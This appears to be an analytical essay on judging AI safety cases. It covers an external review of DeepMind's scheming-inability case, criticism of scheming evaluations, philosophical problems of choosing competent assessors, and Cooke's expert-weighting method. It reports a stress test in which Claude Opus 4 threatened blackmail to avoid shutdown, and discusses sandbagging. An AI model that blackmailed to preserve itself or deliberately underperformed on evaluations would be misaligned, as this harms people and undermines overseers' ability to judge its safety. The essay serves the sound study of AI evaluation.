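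Six people produced *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, each working about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Between them they knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and evaluations, though some had never worked on a safety case. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

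The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and its tests, and for being unusually open about possible objections. But they found important gaps. The test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. The reviewers considered quantifying this support but decided the numbers would be too subjective. They also said the gaps reflected the state of the field and were not peculiar to DeepMind.

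The disagreement may be smaller than the review makes it look. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, which helps in finding faults but not in reaching a balanced verdict. They also held the case to the standards of a real deployment decision, though they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or had meant it as research. If it was research, DeepMind could agree with much of the review and still think the paper had achieved its purpose.

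One of their observations shows how easily a dispute about standards can turn into one about competence. All six had just studied the methods they would use to judge the safety case. Each began by reading it alone, and those with more experience of AI, evaluations and safety assurance immediately spotted more of its problems. The same team also decided what counted as a problem. Spotting more problems looks like a sign of competence, but someone who rejected the methods might reply that the experienced readers had merely applied them more thoroughly.

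### Objections DeepMind could accept on its own terms

Many of the objections don't depend on any special method. The top claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm" in its deployment even if misaligned. Most of the text discusses only severe harm through scheming, and the abstract says "almost certainly incapable", which is weaker than "could not". The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately, assuming that human oversight would prevent other kinds of severe harm too. The argument would then have to cover those other kinds, and it doesn't. DeepMind can narrow the claim or extend the argument without changing its standards.

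The paper doesn't define "severe harm" either, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold, which included more than 100 deaths as well as the financial criterion already mentioned. The paper also leaves unclear whether "internal deployment" means use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. DeepMind could probably have cleared this up in an email, so the objection arose partly because the two sides talked so little.

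DeepMind also cited sources that don't support its claims. It claimed an expert consensus that a misaligned model would need at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm, citing work by Ajeya Cotra and by Richard Ngo and colleagues. According to the reviewers, Cotra's report supports the idea that deliberate scheming takes some situational awareness but doesn't establish how much. Ngo and colleagues also discuss ways a model could go wrong without any. For the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, DeepMind's diagram refers to "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph with an analogy to human employees. Anyone with the papers can check these objections, and a developer who cites sources has already accepted that they should support the claim.

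The tests of situational awareness have a similar problem. Nine of the eleven check much the same thing, whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish its task. The reviewers estimate that the suite contains about three distinct tests. Failing nine versions of one task shows that a model is bad at that task, but is little evidence of anything else. The objection holds by DeepMind's own definition, because DeepMind describes situational awareness as knowing relevant facts, using them and seeking out new information, and the suite doesn't test all of that.

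The reviewers list 20 specific doubts, ten of which they say DeepMind had already raised. These included that its human comparison groups were very small and that its tests might be too hard or too narrow. The two sides agree that these doubts exist but disagree about what follows from them. DeepMind said the doubts were important but expected the case to hold for the near future. The reviewers say a safety case with unanswered doubts is incomplete unless someone has estimated the remaining risk and explained why it is acceptable. This demand comes from safety engineering, but it would be odd for DeepMind to reject it outright, since anyone who calls a doubt important and goes ahead must have some idea of how large it is.

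### Objections that import standards from safety engineering

Other objections rely on rules that DeepMind had no obvious reason to follow. The reviewers listed the places where DeepMind's diagram breaks the rules of a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. For instance, DeepMind attaches test results directly to claims, but the notation requires an argument in between to explain why the results support the claim. Feakins and colleagues make the same complaint about another AI safety case, which supports a claim about cyberattacks with evidence alone.

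DeepMind's safety case needed the missing argument, which would explain why a model that fails these artificial tasks would also fail at real scheming. DeepMind had worried about this itself. It could supply the argument in any notation or in plain prose, so a developer who considers the rule a matter of drawing style can still accept that the argument is needed.

The notation's guidance also discourages arguments in which either of two sub-claims would be enough to support the conclusion, but that rule seems less useful here. Suppose DeepMind is 90 percent confident that the model lacks the necessary stealth and 90 percent confident that it lacks situational awareness, and that the two doubts are independent. If severe harm requires both abilities, DeepMind can be 99 percent confident that the model can't cause it. If either ability alone is enough, the figure is only 81 percent. And if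 one problem could spoil both sets of tests together, the figure is 90 percent even on DeepMind's assumption that harm requires both. DeepMind's confidence should therefore depend on whether harm requires both abilities and whether the doubts are independent. The reviewers dispute that harm requires both, partly because someone might give the model the information it lacks. A rule about the form of arguments can't settle that factual disagreement.

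The reviewers go further when they demand process assurance. Like Feakins and colleagues, they think tests of the finished product are not enough. They say a safety case must also cover how the organisation controls changes, protects its testing equipment, handles commercial pressure and ensures its safety staff are competent. DeepMind might reply that its claim is about what a model can do, and that a good safety culture doesn't make a model less capable.

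This reply works against some of these demands but not others. If engineers keep updating a model, results for one version may not hold for the next, whatever one thinks of safety culture. DeepMind accepted a similar point when it limited its case to the model's immediate successors over about four months. Commercial pressure is also relevant, because the case assumes that people will oversee the model at least as closely as they oversee human employees, and DeepMind had listed economic incentives as a reason to doubt that. Whether staff can report mistakes without blame has much less to do with the argument.

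Feakins and colleagues argue this point more cleverly. The papers that introduced safety cases to frontier AI justified them by their use in safety-critical industries. If AI developers take the name but not the methods, that justification no longer applies. This argument holds developers to an outside standard by appealing to their own reason for writing safety cases. A developer can avoid the objection by saying that it borrowed only the idea of a structured argument, which it found useful in itself, but it would then have to stop appealing to the record of the nuclear and aviation industries.

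The most fundamental objection is that even the best behavioural tests can't be enough on their own for a system that could cause severe harm. The reviewers say that safety engineers typically want such systems to have a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that no known method can establish this by watching behaviour alone. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion uses, testers would need about three billion independent trials without a failure. At one minute each, these would take around 5,700 years.

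This argument was made for machines that exist in small numbers, and part of it is weaker for AI. A developer that ran a million copies of a model at once could finish three billion one-minute trials in about two days. But it couldn't easily show that the trials resemble real use, or that the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. A model that deliberately did badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, would look as safe after three billion of them as after three. DeepMind admitted that it had not ruled this out. It might reply that a model without situational awareness wouldn't know to sandbag, but its evidence that the model lacks it comes from the same tests. That is very close to the circularity in Lynch's fourth condition.

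### The July 2025 criticism of evaluations

Safety engineers have found fault with tests for scheming, and so has the UK's AI Security Institute, which published a report on research in this area in July 2025. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute said that many such studies relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, had weak theoretical foundations and exaggerated their results. It compared them to 1970s research in which scientists, excited by the prospect of talking to apes, read too much into stories of chimpanzees using sign language.

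In a well-known Anthropic test of this kind, Claude Opus 4 read emails showing that a fictional user planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, said the team had closed off harmless options one by one. To stop a model from emailing the chief executive, for instance, they added that the chief executive was on a plane. Lynch said that the model could always have accepted its replacement, and that the point was to make people understand the risk.

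The institute and DeepMind's reviewers worried about opposite errors. The institute thought that researchers had read too much into tests in which models misbehaved, whereas the reviewers thought that DeepMind had read too much into tests in which a model performed poorly at scheming. Both can be right, because a single case of blackmail shows that a model can blackmail under some conditions, but not how often it would do so or why, and failing a task once doesn't even show that the model can't do it.

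Researchers who run these tests replied mainly that the criticism didn't apply to them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, felt that critics were lumping his work in with weaker studies, and the institute had singled out a paper of his for its strong control condition. Sören Mindermann, a co-author of the blackmail study, said that the criticisms applied more selectively than a quick reader might think. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said that the team had always been clear that the blackmail came from a stress test and not from normal use. The institute had itself written that not all of its criticisms applied to every paper, but David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, cited the report as evidence that the evaluations used a flawed method designed to grab headlines.

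None of these replies rejects the institute's standards. Greenblatt's paper is a good defence only if control conditions matter, and Mindermann wished machine-learning researchers had more training in experimental design. The two sides could also settle many of their disputes by experiment. For example, if a model threatens blackmail just as often when it has no reason to protect itself, self-preservation isn't the explanation, and both sides would presumably accept that.

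Mindermann and the institute's researchers differ more over priorities. Mindermann thinks AI changes so fast that researchers also need quick, less rigorous exploration. How much rigour someone would give up for speed depends partly on whether they fear missing a danger more than raising a false alarm. Fogelin mentions in a note that deep disagreements can come from conflicting preferences as well as conflicting beliefs. This disagreement doesn't look very deep, though, since Mindermann wants both kinds of research and the institute's researchers say they take the risks seriously.

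People also disagree about what the word "scheming" means. Harry Mayne, a researcher at Oxford, says that scheming requires intent, so behaviour that researchers have steered a model into may not count. People could agree on what a model did and still disagree about whether it was scheming. But they could also drop the word and ask how often the model does it, and under what conditions. José Orallo of Cambridge thinks safety researchers should be asking those questions anyway.

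### How much of the disagreement is deep

Very little of the disagreement over DeepMind's safety case seems to be deep. Better definitions would deal with the complaints about the top claim, and anyone can check the citations. More varied tests would show whether the model's failures were limited to configuration files. Even the dispute over notation is mostly about missing arguments that DeepMind itself has reason to want. The demand for process assurance is harder to classify, but much of it concerns assumptions about oversight and updates in DeepMind's own argument.

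The best candidate for a deep disagreement is whether behavioural tests could ever be enough to show that a model is safe. Suppose DeepMind ran a hundred varied and realistic tests and Gemini failed them all. A developer who trusted tests would take this as very strong evidence that the model was safe, but the reviewers would still say that tests alone can't support a claim that serious. No further test could settle the dispute, though catching the model sandbagging could, since both sides would then abandon the case.

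But it isn't clear that DeepMind holds the opposing principle. By listing sandbagging as a weakness, it conceded that test results can mislead in the way the reviewers fear. The reviewers, for their part, don't rule out being satisfied. They want behavioural tests alongside other evidence, such as formal analysis, experience in operation and independent assessment, and they suggest that researchers could also examine a model's internal workings. If DeepMind agrees that such evidence would help, the two sides share a standard and disagree about how much evidence a decision of this importance requires. That depends partly on how much risk people are willing to accept, and neither side can prove to the other what that level should be.

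The reviewers ask developers to state in advance what evidence would overturn their conclusions. They could likewise state how much evidence of each kind would persuade them that a model like Gemini was safe. If both they and DeepMind did this, it would be much easier to tell whether they disagree about principles or only about how much evidence is enough.

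## Whether a competence dispute can be resolved without agreed criteria

Even if two sides agree in advance how much evidence would be enough, somebody still has to judge whether the evidence meets that standard. Suppose the control engineer and the statistician each think the other is unfit to judge the chlorine model's safety case. The engineer says the judge must have run a treatment plant, while the statistician says the judge must know how to estimate a failure rate. The regulator is willing to appoint whichever of them is competent, but the two disagree about what competence is.

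### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic would tell the regulator that no reasoned choice is possible:

1. To choose a competent judge for good reasons, the regulator needs a criterion of competence.
2. The two sides dispute which criterion is right.
3. The regulator can end that dispute only by asking a judge who is competent to say which criterion is right, by applying a further criterion, or by simply assuming one.
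4. Asking a competent judge is circular, because finding one was the original problem. A further criterion needs another to support it, and so on without end. An assumption is arbitrary, because the other side can assume the opposite.
5. So the regulator has no good reason to choose one judge over another.

The argument dates back about 1,800 years to Sextus Empiricus, whose *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* describes three problems facing anyone who tries to prove a disputed point: the proof needs a further proof, and so on for ever; it relies on the point in dispute; or it starts from an assumption, in which case the opposite assumption deserves as much credit. He applied this to judges as well as proofs. *Epistemic relativism and the problem of the criterion* (Sankey 2011) quotes his remark that when human and animal senses conflict, we are "rather in need of a judge than competent to pass judgement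 ourselves". Sextus recommended suspending judgement, which he thought brought peace of mind, but for the regulator that would mean refusing the permit.

Modern philosophers call this the problem of the criterion, mainly because of Roderick Chisholm, whose book *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982) borrows a comparison from Descartes. People can sort good apples from bad because they already know how a bad apple looks and tastes. Sorting good beliefs from bad requires a method, but people can check the method only by seeing whether it picks out the good beliefs, which they would already have to recognise.

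Chisholm described three responses. A "methodist" starts with a criterion and uses it to sort the cases. A "particularist" starts with clear cases and works out a criterion from them. A sceptic says that the criterion and the cases depend on each other, and gives up on settling either. A methodist regulator might decide that competence requires ten years' experience, and look for assessors who have it. A particularist regulator might start from the Nimrod's safety case, which was plainly bad, and conclude that anyone who would still approve it isn't competent.

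Chisholm, a particularist, objected that methodists pick a sweeping rule without giving a reason for it, and that the rule may reject good beliefs along with bad ones. For example, David Hume's rule that knowledge must come from sensations implied that nobody can know whether physical objects exist. Chisholm would rather reject the rule, just as the philosopher G. E. Moore would reject any theory that implied he didn't know he had a hand.

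Particularism is less persuasive for AI safety cases. A criterion of knowledge must be wrong if it implies that nobody knows they have hands, but a criterion of competence might well be right even if it implies that nobody is yet competent to say whether a frontier model is scheming. Chisholm also admitted that particularism begs the question against its rivals, though he thought they did no better. His argument for it was that we do know many things, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* points out that this only restates what particularists assume.

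### Checking a source against itself

The circle is harder to spot when the only way to check a source of information is to use it. The philosopher William Alston called this epistemic circularity, and his main example was perception. Someone looks at a cup, believes there is a cup, and counts the belief as a success for eyesight because they can see the cup. Similarly, if the engineer goes back over 50 old verdicts and decides on reflection that all of them were right, the record looks perfect, but a bad assessor who never had second thoughts would have the same record.

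Philosophers disagree about whether people may use a method to show that the same method is good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five who think they may and two who think the circle is vicious. Alston thought that people whose eyesight is in fact reliable can be justified in believing so by relying on what they see, but he recognized that a crystal-gazer could argue the same way. In *Relativism, Particularism and Reflective Equilibrium*, Sankey also relies on actual reliability, which he combines with Chisholm's clear cases to answer relativists.

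That may be a good answer for whichever assessor is reliable. If the engineer is reliable, perhaps the engineer can know it. But the regulator doesn't know which of the two is reliable, and both can offer the same sort of argument.

### Weber's gravitational-wave detector

Collins, the sociologist who argued with LIGO's director, thought he had found the same circle in experimental physics. Feiten summarises the case in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland isolated a large aluminium bar in a vacuum and used crystals to turn its vibrations into an electrical signal. Einstein's theory predicts gravitational waves, which should make such a bar vibrate very slightly. In 1969 Weber claimed to be detecting about seven signals a day. Many physicists doubted it, partly because producing so much radiation would soon have burned up the universe. Six other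 groups looked for the waves and found none.

Collins argued that these failures did not by themselves show that Weber was wrong. To find out whether gravitational waves reach the Earth, physicists need a good detector, which is one that gives the correct result. But the correct result depends on whether the waves reach the Earth. Collins called this the experimenters' regress and concluded that arguing about who had done the experiment competently was the same as arguing about whether the waves were there. Weber criticised all six of the other experiments, and his own critics found fault with five of them.

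The laboratories that Collins watched trying to copy a new laser did not have this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he granted that everybody could use the same test of whether a laser worked, which was whether it could vaporise concrete.

Physicists told Collins that they judged the gravitational-wave experiments partly by the experimenters' personality, nationality and previous failures, and by the prestige of their universities. He inferred that they had no scientific criteria that could decide the matter. In his account, no single result was decisive, and a deliberately forceful attack on Weber by the physicist Richard Garwin turned opinion. Feiten objects that physicists may use unscientific criteria even when they have scientific ones. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) adds that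 some social facts were evidence, because they gave physicists reasons to trust or distrust a colleague. This seems true of previous failures, but hardly of nationality.

The best-known reply to Collins is Allan Franklin's, which he repeats in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998). Franklin thinks physicists had plenty of ordinary reasons to reject Weber's claim. The critics had exchanged data and programs and confirmed one another's results. They had sent pulses of known energy into their detectors and picked them up, which Weber could not do with his. Weber admitted that a programming error had created false coincidences between his two detectors. He had also reported coincidences between detectors whose data were recorded four hours apart. Franklin concedes that nobody applied a formal rule, such as one allowing three errors but not four, but he thinks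 the judgement was reasonable without one.

Franklin is convincing about Weber. Detectors of a different kind first picked up gravitational waves in 2015, and those waves were far too weak for Weber's bars to detect. But Franklin also calls the episode untypical of physics, because people could reasonably doubt whether the test pulses resembled real waves. AI safety cases may have more in common with Weber's bar than with the laser. Researchers can test an assessor on a model trained to have a hidden aim, but a critic can say that an aim that arose on its own would look different, and there is no equivalent of the block of concrete used to test the laser.

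Collins (2011) recalls that by about 1975 no one believed Weber, and that Weber, who died in 2000, never changed his mind. If Franklin is right, the dispute was resolved for everyone except Weber, who had started it.

### Agreeing on cases without a criterion

The sceptic's argument would also imply that nobody can choose a plumber for good reasons, so it is probably flawed. Robert Amico, one of Chisholm's critics, thinks the problem disappears once people realise that no answer could be justified to the sceptic, much as people stop trying to square the circle once they learn it is impossible. Sharon Ryan replied that this sounds like admitting that the sceptic is right. Identifying which steps of the argument fail is more useful, because a regulator could then tell whether they also fail for safety cases.

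The first step is that a reasoned choice needs a criterion. But the engineer and the statistician could have quite different ideas of competence and still agree that the Nimrod's independent adviser, which signed off the work without reading the reports, had not judged it competently. They might also agree about which of 20 old safety cases were sound. The regulator could then see how well each judges those 20 without asking what competence is.

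But agreement about old cases may not help with a new one. Suppose both assessors get all 20 right. The engineer did it by noticing badly run plants and the statistician by noticing missing numbers, and in the old cases these two faults always occurred together. The chlorine model is at a well-run plant and has missing numbers. The assessors disagree about it, and their perfect scores give the regulator no reason to prefer either. Old cases from well-run plants with missing numbers would help, but the two assessors are least likely to agree about those.

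The philosopher Duncan Pritchard thinks that even in much worse disputes, any two people share enough basic commitments to argue from. Lavorerio (2021), in *The Fundamental Model of Deep Disagreements*, replies that Pritchard underestimates how far people can differ over what counts as evidence. Safety assessors probably do not often differ that much, and at least some of their shared cases come from accidents that nobody can deny.

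### When rival criteria do no harm

The two sides may dispute the criterion and still agree on a judge. Suppose the regulator has ten candidates, of whom four meet the engineer's criterion and four meet the statistician's. There are 210 ways to choose four people out of ten, and only 15 of them include none of the four whom the engineer accepts. So even if the two criteria are unrelated, the chance that at least one candidate meets both is 195/210, or about 93 percent. The regulator has good reason to appoint such a candidate, who is competent if either criterion is right.

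The chance that both sides accept at least one of the same candidates is lower when there are few candidates. With five candidates, of whom each side accepts two, it is 70 percent. It can also be zero, for instance if one side accepts only people who have worked for an AI developer and the other excludes them for a conflict of interest. And once a side knows which way a candidate leans, it may find reasons to reject anyone who would rule against it. Both sides should therefore apply their criteria before they know the candidates' opinions, which is difficult in a field where most people know one another.

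A side can also fail by its own criterion, and then nobody needs to decide whose criterion is better. Weber suspected that gravitational waves came in longer pulses than people expected, and he preferred a method of analysis that he thought was better at detecting them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his critics used that method on their own data, searched separately for long pulses, and found nothing.

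A regulator could check an assessor's consistency by giving them 50 safety cases, then the same 50 some months later with the names changed. If the assessor reverses the verdict on 20 of them, at least 20 of the 100 verdicts were wrong, whatever makes a safety case sound, because the same case can't be both sound and unsound.

But people who fail their own test can disown it. Collins thought that Weber weakened his position by agreeing to calibrate his detector with electrostatic pulses. Weber could have objected that a pulse at one end of a bar is not equivalent to a wave acting on the whole bar. Another physicist did raise this objection, and tried to calibrate his own detector with the gravitational pull of a small rotating bar. Collins concluded that a calibration test ends an argument only because it restricts how people may interpret their results, and Weber could have refused the restriction.

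A side that refuses to accept the result of a competence test can lose credibility with observers. A regulator can count how often a side has changed its test after failing it. One change may be an honest correction, but a side that has made four is probably protecting its conclusion. Even then, the regulator has learned only that this side is unreliable, and the other side may be no better.

### Adjusting criteria and cases to each other

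People often end disputes over criteria by using judgments about cases to correct the criteria and the criteria to correct those judgments, a process called "reflective equilibrium". The third step and Chisholm's list both leave this out. According to Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, Thomas Kelly has since described a spectrum of views between starting from criteria and starting from cases.

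For example, the statistician might say at first that a competent assessor never approves a safety case without a measured failure rate. The engineer describes a plant whose pump is too small to deliver a harmful dose. The statistician accepts that this plant needs no measured rate, and now asks for one only where the design doesn't rule out the hazard. The engineer, in turn, might start by claiming that experience is what makes an assessor competent. The statistician brings up the Nimrod, whose safety case involved three experienced organisations. The engineer now wants experience plus proof that the assessor read the evidence. They still disagree, but less than before, and neither had to accept the other's criterion first.

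Imre Lakatos had explained how scientists can rationally change their theories given some standards. In 1974 his colleague, the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, asked him on what basis they can rationally change the standards themselves. Larry Laudan answered that aims, methods and factual beliefs can all correct one another. John Worrall objected that if nothing stays fixed, scientists can claim progress only by the standards they happen to hold now. According to Sankey, Laudan replied that a standard needs a justification whether or not it ever changes. Worrall thought that demands for justification never end, so at some point one has to hold to a standard without justifying it further.

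Laudan seems right that fixing a standard doesn't make it better justified. That doesn't help the regulator much, because two people who adjust their views separately can each reach a consistent position and still disagree. The engineer might dismiss the Nimrod as an exception, while the statistician might dismiss the plant with the small pump. They are more likely to agree if they work through the same cases together, but agreement isn't guaranteed.

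Collins and Franklin's own dispute over Weber is an encouraging example. Early on, they insulted each other. In a joint chapter published in 2016, they describe their remaining disagreement, which is still strong, as one about historical method and what particular physicists intended, no longer about deep principles of knowledge. They attribute the change to a revolution in their whole field, where it had become impossible to deny that social factors play some part in the acceptance of results. The chapter appeared 22 years after Franklin's best-known attack on Collins, which is too long for a company that wants to switch on its model next month.

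### Lynch's practical reasons for open methods

Michael Lynch offers another response to the third step, arguing that two sides in a deep disagreement may still have practical reasons to prefer some methods to others.

Lavorerio describes Lynch's thought experiment, the Method Game. The players will one day live in another world, and must choose which methods of finding things out that world will favour in its schools and research. They don't know what education, ethnicity or social class they will have there, or which methods will lead to the truth. Lynch thinks that self-interested players would choose methods that are repeatable, adaptable, public and widespread, because anybody could use them and check the results. In the chlorine dispute, that would favour written calculations and published tests over one engineer's trained eye.

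Klemens Kappel objects that the quality of a method depends on what the world is like, so players who know nothing about the world can't choose sensibly. Lavorerio applies this objection to publicity, arguing that if God existed and spoke only to a chosen few, people would do better to rely on those few than on methods open to everyone. Similarly, if good safety assessment depends, like building Collins's laser, on skill that people can't write down, a rule that favours open methods will exclude some of the best assessors.

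This is a good objection to the claim that Lynch has shown open methods to be more reliable, but it is weaker against a more modest use of his argument. Two convinced opponents have to pretend not to know which method works, but the regulator really doesn't know. It therefore makes sense for the regulator to prefer a method whose mistakes other people can find, and to depart from it only when there is evidence that an unwritten skill gets better results.

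### How much the two sides have to share

How far two assessors can get in resolving a dispute over competence depends on what they share. From most to least, they might share full criteria of competence, some clear cases, some statistical assumptions, a procedure, or nothing. Suppose again that the engineer approves the chlorine model's safety case, the statistician rejects it, and each denies that the other is competent to judge it.

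If the engineer and the regulator agreed on full criteria, they could resolve the dispute in the most demanding sense, with one giving the other a reason that it accepts. Say they agree that a competent assessor checks, for every hazard, how often it arises and how often the safeguard fails. The regulator reads the engineer's notes and finds nothing about how often the model overdoses the water, and the engineer admits that half of the assessment is missing. The main difficulty is then telling whether someone's work meets the criteria, which "Making the argument checkable by more people" covers.

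Even so, agreeing on the wording of a criterion may not be enough. In 2014 the creationist Ken Ham debated the science presenter Bill Nye. Lavorerio observes that Ham would fully agree that the way to learn about the distant past is to find the best explanation of the historical and fossil record. But Ham thinks the record doesn't support an old Earth. The engineer could similarly claim that 20 years of running pumps is a check on how often overdoses happen.

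Suppose instead that the engineer and the statistician share no criteria but agree on which ten of 20 old safety cases are sound and which ten are unsound. Both then judge the cases in a fair test of the kind discussed in "Testing assessors on questions with known answers". The engineer approves nine of the sound cases and six of the unsound ones, while the statistician approves seven of the sound cases and one of the unsound ones. Having agreed to the answers beforehand, the engineer may accept that the statistician is much better at catching unsound cases. Even if the engineer doesn't, the regulator can still conclude this. Clear cases can therefore resolve a competence dispute for a third party, and sometimes for both sides.

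The test results do less to settle the dispute about the chlorine model itself. If the test measured the two assessors' error rates correctly, and their errors are independent, the engineer will approve and the statistician will reject a sound case 27 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.3) and an unsound case 54 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.9). A regulator who started at even odds should therefore be only about 67 percent sure that the safety case is unsound.

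If the two can't agree about any past case, they may still accept some statistical assumptions, for example that assessors who work separately make their mistakes independently, and that most of them are right more often than not. Suppose the regulator asks seven assessors, including these two, to judge the same 100 cases. Six of them mostly agree with one another, and the engineer agrees with them about as often as chance would predict. Given the assumptions, the engineer is probably guessing. "Estimating competence when no answers are known" deals with such methods. They can resolve the dispute for the regulator, but only as far as the regulator has reason to believe the assumptions. The engineer can reply that the other six learned from the same textbooks and miss the same problems, and more verdicts from those six wouldn't show whether this is true.

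The two sides may reject the assumptions as well but still agree on a procedure. For example, each names one assessor, those two choose a third, and the third person's verdict stands. This settles the dispute, though the loser may remain as sure as ever that the winner can't judge safety cases. "Deciding who judges when the disagreement remains" compares procedures of this kind. A procedure can sometimes do more than settle the dispute. Two people who could never agree on which old cases were sound might let somebody else choose cases for a test and then find the results hard to dismiss.

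If the two sides have no common ground, neither can persuade the other and no settlement will satisfy them both, but the regulator still has to act. Barker (2023), in *Deep Disagreement, Epistemic Norms, and Epistemic Self-trust*, distinguishes whether people can rationally resolve such a disagreement from what they should believe and what they should do, and notes that answering one of these questions need not settle the others.

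The regulator may also be able to show that an assessor's complaint fails by that assessor's own standard. Suppose the engineer's only complaint is that the statistician has never run a treatment plant, and the regulator discovers that the statistician ran one for six years. The regulator then has a good reason to dismiss the complaint, even if the engineer immediately thinks of another. Otherwise, the regulator can still use its legal power to grant or refuse the permit, but at least one of the assessors will still think the wrong person decided.

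## Testing assessors on questions with known answers

When two assessors agree on which old arguments are sound, a regulator can use those arguments as a test. Suppose assessors A and B each read 20 short safety arguments, ten of which have a serious flaw. Only the examiner knows which ten. A flags eight of the flawed arguments and two of the sound ones, while B flags five of each.

A and B look equally strict, since each flagged ten arguments. But A flagged flawed arguments four times as often as sound ones, and B flagged both equally often. Now they read a new safety case, which the regulator thinks has a 30 percent chance of being flawed. If A flags it, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a flaw as:

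(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63 percent

If A approves it, the probability falls to about 10 percent. B's verdict leaves it at 30 percent either way.

Twenty arguments make a short test, though. Someone who flagged ten of them at random would do at least as well as A about once in 87 attempts, so a large pool of candidates would probably include a few lucky guessers. A's true rates may also differ from 80 and 20 percent. If the regulator considered every possible rate equally likely before the test, A's flag should raise the probability of a flaw only to about 56 percent.

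### Cooke's classical model

Assessors also have to estimate quantities, such as how many overdoses a sensor will miss in a year. They aren't expected to be exact, so the examiner has to judge whether they expressed the right amount of uncertainty. The best-known method for this is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. Analysts have since used it on nuclear safety, food-borne disease and melting ice sheets.

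*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes how the analyst starts by collecting test questions from the experts' field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. One example from American public health, given in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), is how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested in 2016 contained salmonella. The answer was 200. Each expert gives three numbers. The true value should have a 5 percent chance of being below the low number, a 50 percent chance of being below the middle one, and a 5 percent chance of being above the high one.

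These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. Over many questions, an expert whose uncertainty is right should find 5 percent of the true values in the lowest interval, 45 percent in each of the middle two and 5 percent in the highest. To see how far an expert departs from this pattern on M questions, the analyst calculates:

D = 2M × [ s1 ln(s1/0.05) + s2 ln(s2/0.45) + s3 ln(s3/0.45) + s4 ln(s4/0.05) ]

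Here s1 to s4 are the shares of true values that fell in each interval, and ln is the natural logarithm. A perfect match gives a D of zero. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose uncertainty was exactly right would get a D at least this large by chance. The analyst estimates it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is only a rough approximation when there are few questions.

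With ten questions, the best possible result is one, four, four and one, which scores 0.83. A result of one, six, two and one scores 0.39, but Hanea and Nane consider both results good and warn against reading much into the difference in scores. An overconfident expert, with three true values falling below their low numbers and three above their high numbers, would score only about 0.002.

An expert who gave very wide ranges could still score well on calibration. If all ten true values fell inside the ranges, with five on each side of the middle numbers, the calibration score would be 0.55. Cooke therefore added an information score, which is higher when an expert's probability is more concentrated. For a percentage, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 gets an information score of 1.14, while one who answers 30, 50 and 70 gets 0.55. The analyst averages the information score over all the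 questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, but it is zero if their calibration score falls below a cut-off. The analyst usually picks the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions. Calibration affects the weights much more than information does because it varies much more. Someone with a calibration score of 0.83 and an information score of 0.55 would get about 200 times the weight of someone with scores of 0.002 and 1.14, even without a cut-off. For the real questions, the analyst averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights.

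Many experts do badly on these tests. Cooke and his co-authors reviewed the results of 530 specialists whom analysts had chosen for their credentials. About three-quarters had calibration scores below 0.05, the level at which statisticians would usually reject the hypothesis that an expert's stated uncertainty is accurate.

### Whether the weights work on new questions

The obvious alternative to weighting experts by performance is to give them all the same weight. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared the two approaches in 33 studies that organisations had commissioned since 2006. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them. But they used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them, which gives performance weights an unfair advantage.

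Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, had already tested the method on questions that played no part in setting the weights. Clemen took 14 earlier studies, removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights won in nine of the 14 studies, and luck alone would produce at least that many wins about one time in five. Cooke checked half of these figures and confirmed them.

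Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert had put the chance of heads at 80 percent and another at 20 percent. They have done equally well, so in this example they get equal weight, and the combined forecast is 50 percent. If one tail is removed, the expert who favoured heads looks better and gets four times the weight. The new forecast then gives tails only a 32 percent chance, even though the outcome it has to predict is the removed tail. Removing a head causes the opposite error. The example shows that Clemen's test was biased, but not how large the bias was.

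In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke instead split the questions from each of 13 studies into halves, set weights on each half and tested them on the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. If there were no difference, they would win 20 or more about 0.5 percent of the time. Cooke gives 0.12 percent, but that is the chance of winning more than 20. Colson and Cooke later tried every split that used 80 percent of a study's questions to set weights and the rest to test them. Averaged over the splits, performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, and in an update by Cooke and colleagues they did better in 42 of 49.

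These wins depend on Cooke's scoring method, which multiplies calibration by information. On calibration alone, equal weights did slightly better on new questions in the 49 studies, averaging 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weights won on the combined score because their forecasts were much more concentrated. A regulator who mainly wants to avoid being surprised by a high failure rate might reasonably prefer equal weights, which give a wider range.

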